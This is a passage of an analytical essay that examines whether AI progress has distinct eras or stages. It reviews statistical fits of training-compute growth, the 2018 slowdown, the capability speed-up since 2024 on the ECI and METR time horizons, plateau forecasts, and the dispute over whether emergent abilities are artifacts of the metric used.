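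Spending is the most promising of the three, because it could show, independently of the curve, that something new was driving the growth in compute. The researchers cite what they call rough cost estimates of about $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft program AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These sums were large for the time, though they fall from one project to the next. The researchers concede that without inside knowledge it is hard to tell whether such projects were a new category or a continuation of the trend.

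Sevilla and colleagues call the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions of our paper" in their summary. In the paper's conclusion, they add that they are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular models. Both warnings are easy to miss because the eras are in the paper's title.

### The slowdown of 2018

The next analyses tested whether compute growth among the largest models had changed pace. Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, took the same database and kept only models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. A line with a slowdown fit the data better than a straight line by 32 BIC points, and Lohn describes a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence.

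In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the work with 333 compute estimates for the period since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It also replaced the old definition of the frontier, based on a rule of 0.76 standard deviations, with a simpler one that counts a model if it ranked among the ten largest when it was released. On the same data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7-fold a year and the new one 5.3-fold, so about a third of the frontier's apparent growth rate depends on the definition used.

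Epoch AI tried a straight line, a line with a bend, and a curve that can also jump. The BIC scores (lower is better) are comparable only within a row.

| Models counted, 2010 to May 2024 | Straight line | Line with a bend | Bend and jump | Yearly growth after the bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 1351.86 | 1358.09 | 1361.33 | 5.6-fold |
| Top ten, with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 239.34 | 201.42 | 195.13 | 3.3-fold |
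| Top ten, without them | 222.43 | 201.50 | 203.22 | 4.2-fold |

The straight line's lead of about six points among all notable models would count as strong on Lohn's scale, but it is not robust. When Epoch AI redrew the sample at random 1,000 times, the line with a bend scored better in 42 percent of cases. The best date for the bend was December 2018, but the range across the redrawn samples was late 2013 to late 2023, most of the period. The range for growth after the bend reached more than 100,000-fold a year, because a bend near the end of the series leaves very few models to fit. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration and kept the straight line, with growth of 4.1-fold a year.

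For the ten largest models, the line with a bend beat the straight line in every redrawn sample. The best date for this bend was January 2018, less than a year before the best date for notable models, but it was a strong slowdown, while the bend among notable models was a weak speed-up. A forecaster who said that "AI compute" changed pace in 2018 could be describing the slowdown or the speed-up.

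Two Go programs from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, strongly affect the result. They used so much compute that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Without them, the advantage of the bend over the straight line shrinks from 38 BIC points to 21, the preferred curve no longer includes a jump, and growth after the bend rises from 3.3- to 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data, which is not how developers train typical modern models. This is a sensible reason, but it depends on a judgment about what kind of model each program is, which can't be derived from the curve.

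The slowdown appears with or without the two unusual AlphaGo programs. A jump or a bend also fit better than a straight line for nearly every other frontier size that Epoch AI tried, from the top five to the top twenty. But the BIC scores probably overstate the evidence for a break. BIC treats the models as independent, and these are not, because a model enters the sample only if it used more compute than all but nine of its predecessors. Epoch AI also tested each curve on held-out data. Without the AlphaGo programs, the bend reduced the average squared error only from 0.53 to 0.51, a small gain given its good BIC score.

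Language models have their own boundary, around the middle of 2020. Epoch AI found that training compute for all notable language models since June 2017 grew steadily, by 9.5-fold a year. Among the ten largest, however, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year in mid-2020, close to the launch of GPT-3. Epoch AI thinks language models grew faster early on because they started out small, and that once they were as large as anything else in AI, they could grow only as fast as the frontier did. On this reading, they had caught up by around the launch of GPT-3, and no new growth rule began then. Epoch AI chose June 2017 as the starting date partly because Google researchers published the Transformer, a landmark, that month, and partly because it had only 21 compute estimates for earlier language models.

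### Explanations that came afterwards

Epoch AI searched for the date of the slowdown before looking for a cause. It suggests that the cause was a "compute overhang". Between about 2010 and 2018, researchers ran experiments that were smaller than the available hardware allowed. When they saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up training quickly on existing chips. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which take longer to build, so growth slowed.

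Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation and says it lacks the information to tell what caused the slowdown. But Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reports that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models to pass 10²³ operations, in 2017, two years before language models did. At least one company could therefore go well past the supposed limit before the slowdown began. The explanation could still hold, because game simulations may be easier to spread over many machines than ordinary training is, but showing this would require hardware records.

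Others had offered different causes for what is probably the same slowdown. Sevilla and colleagues had noticed slower growth among the large-scale models they studied. They suggested several possible causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept secret, but said the slower growth might also be noise. Lohn pointed to diminishing returns and expected companies to become more reluctant to pay for ever larger models.

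These explanations lead to different forecasts. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, growth should have recovered when the shortage ended. If diminishing returns caused it, growth should have slowed further. If the cause was the end of an overhang, growth should settle at a new, fairly steady rate, set by how fast developers can build clusters.

The latest figures fit steady growth best. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in 2026, still shows the training compute of frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90 percent range of 4- to 6-fold a year. This counts against a continuing slowdown of the kind Lohn expected. It only modestly supports the overhang explanation, because growth would also be steady if the 2018 slowdown had some other cause that ended quickly. The dashboard reports no change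 in the compute trend in 2024, when scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index began to rise faster.

### Trying the rates on later models

If an era has its own rule of growth, that rule should hold for models the analysts had not yet seen. Epoch AI ran such a check by projecting from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ operations in May 2020, to GPT-4 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The same calculation can be applied to the growth rates from the earlier papers.

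| Rate applied from GPT-3 onward | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's modern era, doubling every 3.4 months | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Top ten models from 2010 to June 2020, 6.9-fold a year | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Deep Learning Era, doubling every 5.7 months | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Large-Scale Era, doubling every 9.9 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's estimates of the actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

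GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are the kind of model the Large-Scale Era was supposed to describe, but projecting from its growth rate gives a compute figure about six times too low for GPT-4 and nearly nine times too low for Gemini Ultra. Even the fastest rate in its 95 percent range gives a figure about three times too low for GPT-4. The Deep Learning rate, which Sevilla and colleagues measured on the models they considered ordinary, gives the right answer for both. A projection from one starting model can be that accurate only by luck, and the estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are uncertain too. But starting from another model would move all the projections up or down together and would not make the Large-Scale rate steep enough to match the growth that followed.

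The table gives more support to the slowdown. A forecaster who fitted one line to the largest models of the 2010s, and saw no change in 2018, would have overestimated the training compute of GPT-4 by a factor of about three and that of Gemini Ultra by a factor of more than five.

### What lasted, and what the names did

The finding that compute growth sped up around 2010 has held up. OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues both observed it using different sets of models, and no reasonable error in the old figures would remove it. It is less certain that the speed-up was a boundary, meaning a change at a particular time. The 2022 paper had only 19 models from before 2010, spread over nearly six decades, and Epoch AI notes that growth might have been accelerating smoothly all along. Its 2024 fits could not settle this because they start in 2010, at the supposed boundary. OpenAI's 2018 analysis had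 the same limitation.

Epoch AI later dropped the 2015 split. With three times the data, it described the same large models, without needing a second trend, as a frontier that grew quickly until about 2018 and more slowly after that. The September 2025 version of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a single growth rate of 4.4-fold a year for notable models since 2010.

Each of these boundaries seems to have at least some basis in the data. OpenAI's date came from a famous event, but it sits near a change that anyone looking at the data would find. The Large-Scale Era began as a pattern that careful researchers saw on a chart and later turned into a rule. Its name made the pattern look more settled than they believed it was. "Large-scale" also suggests that a new kind of corporate project caused the split, which the compute figures could not establish. Nobody has named an era after the 2018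 slowdown, although it has better statistical support than the split.

The term "large-scale" remained in use after the era ended, but its meaning changed. In 2022 it meant a model that was large for its time. Epoch AI now applies it to any model trained with more than 10²³ operations, a fixed threshold that some regulatory frameworks also use. More models pass this threshold as compute grows, and the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, some 5,000 times the threshold. The definition of "frontier" has also changed, from the top ten models in the 2024 analysis to the top five today. A reader who compares growth rates for "frontier" or "large-scale" models from different years could easily mistake a change of definition for a new stage.

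## The change of pace in AI capabilities since 2024

Frontier training compute kept growing at about the same rate through 2024, but scores on capability tests began to rise faster. This change of pace is the strongest current example of a stage that analysts found in data. It appears on several measures, and Epoch AI and METR publish enough of their data for others to check it. There is good evidence that the pace changed, but much weaker evidence about when and why.

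### Epoch AI's two lines

Epoch AI based its estimate of a 90 percent speed-up on the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines to their scores, with the lines meeting at a single date. It tried 5,000 dates and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and by 15.5 points per year after it.

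The two lines had a BIC score of 47.0, against 50.4 for a single line. A gap of 3.4 points is moderate evidence, short of the 5 to 10 points that Lohn called strong in his work on training compute. Epoch AI also redrew its sample 2,000 times, and two lines scored better about 80 percent of the time. The 90 percent range for the new pace was 1.3 to 3.1 times the old pace. Some speed-up is likely, but it could have been fairly small.

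The old pace is also an average of two different periods. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. That is about 17 points a year, faster than the pace after the break. Over the next 13 months the record rose by only 1.5 points. The same 17 models could therefore fit a story of fast progress with a pause after GPT-4. That story depends on four models from before 2023, and Epoch AI warns that scores from those years are very uncertain. The earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, has a range of 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the early models does not change its conclusions much, but without them the slow period before the break lasts only about a year.

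METR's time horizon also grew faster from October 2024, by 40 percent in Epoch AI's fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of recent models with 228 tasks instead of 170. With the new tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onward. With the old tasks, it doubled every 109 days from 2024 onward. Growth looked faster with the new tasks mainly because the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

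The speed-up appears with either set of tasks, but its size depends on which set METR uses. It may also depend on measuring tasks by how long they take people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, and the best models crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024.

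### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI ran a more demanding test. It fitted different curves only to models released up to a certain date, then checked which curve best predicted the later ones. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve classification problems.

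For the mathematics index, Epoch AI assumed that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)), where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimated all three from the models' right and wrong answers, then rescaled the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150, as they do on the ECI. Epoch AI built the WeirdML index in a similar way.

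It then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score and *t* is the number of years since the first model in the data.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *a* + *bt* | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | Differs between the types |
| One line or two | A break wherever BIC favours one | Changes once, if at all |
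| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | Rises, depending on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

For METR's measure, *y* is already a logarithm, so a straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially.

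To test the curves on the ECI, Epoch AI fitted each one to models released up to June 2024 and predicted the later scores. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this until it had used all the data. Each time, it measured the errors for the next model alone and for all models released within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen the six-month error as the main measure in advance, so it couldn't pick the period that gave the most interesting result.

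Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because many releases close together can look like faster progress. One version included only record-setting models, and another included all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used a score for every day instead of every release. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

On the three measures where the reasoning split predicted best, reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several smooth curves predicted almost as well. To identify them, Epoch AI repeated the analysis leaving out one model at a time, or a tenth of the days, and counted any curve that beat the best one in at least 5 percent of these reruns. Epoch AI calls this technique approximate and says it cannot pin down a precise growth rate. The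 choice of curve greatly affects forecasts, because two straight lines imply steady progress from here on, while the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

The reasoning split also had an advantage over the other curves because it uses a new model's type as well as its release date, while they use only the date. To use the split in the summer of 2024, a forecaster would have needed to know that OpenAI was about to release a new type of model. Epoch AI chose the six-month period in advance, but it chose the two types in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had done well. The split may still be right, but part of its success is due to hindsight.

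On the WeirdML index, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions developers have not been training them for. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before the first reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. Its result is therefore weak evidence against a general speed-up. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they are only weak evidence that progress sped up in general.

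### Dating the change

If OpenAI's first reasoning models caused the speed-up, it should start with their release on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for the break in the ECI runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the release. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024, just after the release, but the LessWrong fit to the same measure put it in February or March.

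The LessWrong analysis then refitted the lines many times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date was 2024.31, or late April, and 95 percent of the dates fell before the middle of May. This method makes the date look more certain than it is, because the reduced samples share most of their models and so give more similar results than entirely new samples would. For a simple average, the spread would be only about half as wide as it should be.

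One commenter thought the cleanest explanation for the change of pace was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. After looking at the plot, the commenter suggested that the break could safely move to about mid-2024 if that better fit what people already knew about the field.

Using outside knowledge to date the break is fine in principle. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of each date after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by how well it fits the data. But if many dates fit about equally well, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Someone who credits reinforcement learning will put the break when developers adopted it, and someone who credits o1-preview will put it in September. Either can then show a chart that bends exactly where they expected, but the bend isn't evidence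 for their theory because they used the theory to choose the date.

There are better reasons to suspect that April is too early, and they don't assume any particular cause. Epoch AI's first fit forced its two lines to meet, so it couldn't show a jump in scores. If scores jumped in September and also began to rise faster, the steeper line would have to start before September to reach the higher scores.

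The lines that Epoch AI fitted to reasoning and non-reasoning models in September 2026 show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line and rises 7.8 points a year faster. Extended backwards, the lines cross 4.7/7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. A sudden change in September could therefore look like a bend in late winter or spring.

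The data behind the April date may also contain a mistake. They include one entry for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3, the highest until September. Epoch AI's later table lists two versions, one from May that scored 127.2 and one from September that scored 132.7. If the earlier entry combined the May version's date with the September version's score, it put a high score four months too early, which would tend to make the break look earlier too.

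### Sorting models by type

Sorting models by date shows when the record began to rise faster, but they can also be sorted by type to compare reasoning models with others. In the September 2026 data, the record for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year and the record for non-reasoning models by 6. Progress might still have been faster than 6 points a year if nobody had invented reasoning models, because developers who expect reasoning models to do well will put their best researchers and most of their computing power into them. Other models would then improve more slowly, even if they could have kept up given the same effort.

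Epoch AI's sorting rule also depends partly on release date. It counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven listed exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The non-reasoning line therefore stops in February 2025, although developers kept releasing models without long reasoning. Kimi K2 Instruct, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6 in July 2025, three points more than GPT-4.5. Moonshot released a separate "Thinking" version four months later, but the rule counts both as reasoning models.

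A single line does not fit the non-reasoning models very well either. In Epoch AI's table, their record rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to April 2024, then by 10 points in the next ten and a half months, or about 11 points a year. These models seem to have sped up too, starting in spring 2024. Each score is uncertain by several points, but this is the best evidence that something other than o1-preview started the change.

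In METR's data, o1-preview doesn't stand out as the start of a new stage. Its estimated time horizon was 22 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that neither model is clearly ahead.

The clearest sign that training for reasoning raises scores comes from two models by another Chinese company, DeepSeek. It released V3 in December 2024 and, a month later, R1, which it made by training the same underlying model to reason. V3 scored 133.1 on the ECI and R1 scored 139.7, and their ranges do not overlap. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about a year. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a fifth of the 3.4 × 10²⁴ used to train V3. The time horizon rose less clearly, from 18 to 27 minutes. But one pair of models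 can show only a jump in level, not whether growth was faster afterwards.

### Rival causes

Long reasoning was only one of several changes that happened at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that developers also did more reinforcement learning after initial training and let models use more computing power when answering. The organization's "reasoning" category combines all three changes.

Reinforcement learning could explain why some models improved before o1-preview. It works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024. Some people on LessWrong guessed at the time that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning, which only Anthropic's training records could confirm. Others suggested that the cause was cleaner training data or more data about software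 engineering. Participants ruled out an older technique, training on human ratings, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in January 2022.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), an online post, estimates that time horizons grew about tenfold a year from 2024, up from about threefold before, and expects the slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could multiply it many times over at little cost. Once it takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. The post adds that progress would also slow soon if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that computing power used to produce answers drove most of the recent gains.

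If the old pace returns after two years, time horizons will be about ten times longer than they would otherwise have been, and will then grow at the same rate as before 2024. The supposed new stage would have been a two-year jump in level. Epoch AI's "overhang" explanation for the compute slowdown of 2018 has the same form.

Readers of the post found a possible early sign of such a slowdown in the horizon METR publishes for an 80 percent success rate. One commenter thought this horizon had grown fast until OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and then returned to its earlier slope, while the 50 percent horizon kept rising quickly. But the newest 50 percent estimates are very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026, twice the previous record, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The model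 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so there was little to set an upper limit. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the latest apparent acceleration is real.

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the speed-up, the gains should be smaller on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included such tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the explanation, but they show only that models are weaker on such tasks. To show slower growth, METR would need scores from earlier models on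 the same tasks.

WeirdML fits this explanation less well, because progress on it did not speed up even though a computer can score its tasks automatically. The explanation would have to be narrowed to the claim that models improved fastest on the specific kinds of task, and with the specific tools, that developers used in training.

Some evidence also comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam looks at the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80 percent of the time. He finds that this length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but if the gap persists, the stage that began in 2024 may turn out to describe AI's progress on tests much better than its progress on real work.

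### A forecast of a plateau

Ge and colleagues agree that reasoning drove the recent gains, but they expect progress to level off. In the version of their model that they fitted to data, a model released on date *d* has a time horizon of

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

Here *b* and *r* are S-curves for the underlying language model and for reasoning, and the two γs set how much each contributes. For a non-reasoning model, *r* is zero. As in Epoch AI's reasoning split, reasoning models can start at a higher level and improve at a different rate. The forecasts differ because Epoch AI's lines keep rising, while an S-curve flattens.

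Ge and colleagues put the inflection point of the first curve, where it begins to flatten, at 21 November 2024 and that of the second at 6 June 2026. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point, so neither factor in the formula could double after June 2026. The time horizon would therefore stay below four times its June 2026 level unless another breakthrough added a third curve.

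Ge and colleagues fitted the model to only 15 record-setting systems and measured its errors on those same systems. They also measured errors in the horizon itself instead of its logarithm, so an error of half an hour on the newest system counts for much more than a tenfold error on GPT-3.5, whose horizon was under a minute. A single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, the two-curve model 204 and METR's exponential 340. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, since METR fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon.

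Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simplified version in which ability is a product of S-curves. Ability grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection point. Its growth rate can only fall, because the logarithm of every S-curve bends downward throughout, and so does the sum of such logarithms. The simplified version therefore can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. In the fitted version, the speed-up has to come from the reasoning factor, which they switch on for reasoning models and leave off for the rest, so the boundary comes from how they sorted the models.

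A later version for the machine-learning conference ICML replaces the original title, which was a question, with a much firmer one, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract still has the modest aim of showing that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, without offering a rigorous forecast in their place.

The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, when the best models had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so its ceiling was probably three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 was released in November 2025, five days after the last model in the data. METR estimated its horizon at 4.8 hours on the old tasks and 5.3 on the new ones, though the ranges around these estimates were wide enough to include the ceiling. For Opus 4.6, released the following February, even the lower end of METR's range was 5 hours.

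Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) lists the paper first among mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten, and says that the next model released after the analysis broke its forecast. This is a little unfair to the two-curve model, because until about 3 July 2026 its forecast was close to METR's original exponential, which doubled every seven months. At that rate, the 2.7-hour horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 would have grown to about 3.6 hours by February. Opus 4.6 was well above that, so it counts against METR's original trend as much as against the two S-curves.

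Later results show little sign of a plateau. The ECI record rose from 153.1 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, slightly above Epoch AI's straight line for reasoning models. METR's November 2026 update is a better test because it came after the two forecasts diverge. Newsroom America, summarising a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says some capabilities were still improving exponentially. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so its new estimates are not directly comparable with those Ge and colleagues used. The result is still evidence against flattening in mid-2026, though a slowdown in 2027 remains possible.

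Alexander argues that when people don't understand what drives a trend, they should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under a standard version of this rule, the probability that a trend *A* years old will end within two years is 2/(*A* + 2). Alexander starts the trend in 2019, a date he calls somewhat arbitrary. That makes the trend seven years old, with a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. If the current trend began with the change of pace in 2024, it was about two years old when he wrote, and the chance rises to 50 percent.

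## Thresholds that depend on how ability is measured

The 2024 speed-up appears in test scores, and every score depends on a rule for turning answers into numbers. Some rules make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, so a forecaster who sees a new stage on a chart has to check the scoring rule as well as the dates.

### Ten steps in a row

Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. It then completes the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

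| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.65 | 6.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 5.6% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 19.7% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 59.9% |

If each row is a new model, the average number of correct steps rises in a straight line, but the rate of full success stays below 3 percent for the first five models and then climbs to 60 percent by the tenth. The tenth model adds 25 points, which is more than the eighth model's total score. A small test makes the ability seem to appear even more suddenly. On 100 such tasks, the third model would more likely than not complete none, and a reader would conclude that it lacked the ability.

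On a logarithmic scale, the same results look like a slowdown, because full success rises 2.6-fold between the first two models and only 1.7-fold between the last two. The ten models therefore show steady progress on one chart, an acceleration on another and a slowdown on a third.

The threshold can still matter to users, since someone who needs a correct ten-digit answer gets little from nine correct digits. But the success rate would pass 50 percent with the seventh model on a three-step task and only with the tenth on a ten-step task, so even a real threshold for one use does not necessarily mark a new stage for AI as a whole.

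### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that seem to appear suddenly. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On the paper's charts, scores stay near chance as training compute grows, then rise well above chance. GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations. LaMDA, a family of Google models, needed about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

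One example shows why a failure shouldn't be treated as permanent. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame, but Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change of design, using about eight times as much training compute.

The thresholds also varied from model to model. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Training models to follow instructions seemed at first to help only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got it to help a model with 11 billion. Wei and colleagues therefore warned against treating a threshold as a fixed property of an ability.

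They had also considered the scoring rule. Requiring an exact match on a long answer, they wrote, "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". For six tasks they measured the loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the right answer. The loss fell even among small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model picks one answer without a long chain of steps.

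Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made scoring the main explanation. They assumed that the loss on each token, a word or part of a word, falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α, with α below zero

The probability of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−loss), and the probability of *L* correct tokens in a row is about *p*^*L*, as in the ten-step example. If researchers instead count the wrong tokens, they get about *L*(1 − *p*), which falls smoothly.

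"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on the scoring method, using models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had to match exactly, scores on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. The same outputs improved smoothly when scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

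They then examined claims about BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigned the correct option the highest probability. For LaMDA, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification.

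Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a scoring rule can create a threshold, but not that scoring rules created all the published ones. Many BIG-Bench tasks have several scoring rules, and the 92 percent figure would mean less if most tasks used only those two.

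The paper says it does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer used stronger wording when he told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work had fully ruled out emergence.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some of the later evidence supports the doubters. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a similar test, C-Eval, at points during their training, and scored them by accuracy, the probability they gave the correct option, and the Brier score. All three measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level, then improved. A stretched scale can't easily explain this, because if the models had been getting steadily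 better at telling right answers from wrong ones, the probability they gave the correct option should have risen above its chance level of 25 percent from the start.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, makes a similar objection and lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation, where it reports jumps under continuous measures too. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring models. For four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is below the cutoff for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

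Researchers can also look for a real jump by training the same model many times from different random starting points. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this with small models learning addition. It scored each model by its worst loss on any token of the answer, a measure that changes continuously, and the results still fell into separate clusters. Average performance across runs could therefore rise smoothly as more runs succeed, even if few individual models perform at an intermediate level.

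Jumps can also be hidden inside a single training run. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, point out that the total loss can fall smoothly even when a model learns many skills abruptly at different times. To find the separate skills, they split each change in the loss among different directions in which the network's parameters were moving. They then grouped the training examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

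Researchers tested the new method on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered only the position of each digit. The new method also recovered the skill of carrying a digit, which the researchers had not specified in advance. But their formula dates a breakthrough to the moment when improvement accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a moment. The match with a recognisable skill is therefore better evidence of a breakthrough than the date is.

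In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this research and conclude that scoring rules explain some reported jumps but not all. One of their best examples is induction heads, parts of a network that help it continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. To measure how much a model gains from earlier text, researchers subtract its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th. This difference changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, as the induction heads formed, while the total loss curve had only a small bump.

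Evidence for a causal link comes from an experiment in which researchers changed the network's design so that the necessary circuit could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to benefit from earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. This is much stronger evidence for a boundary than a bend in a curve, because the researchers could move the boundary by changing its supposed cause.

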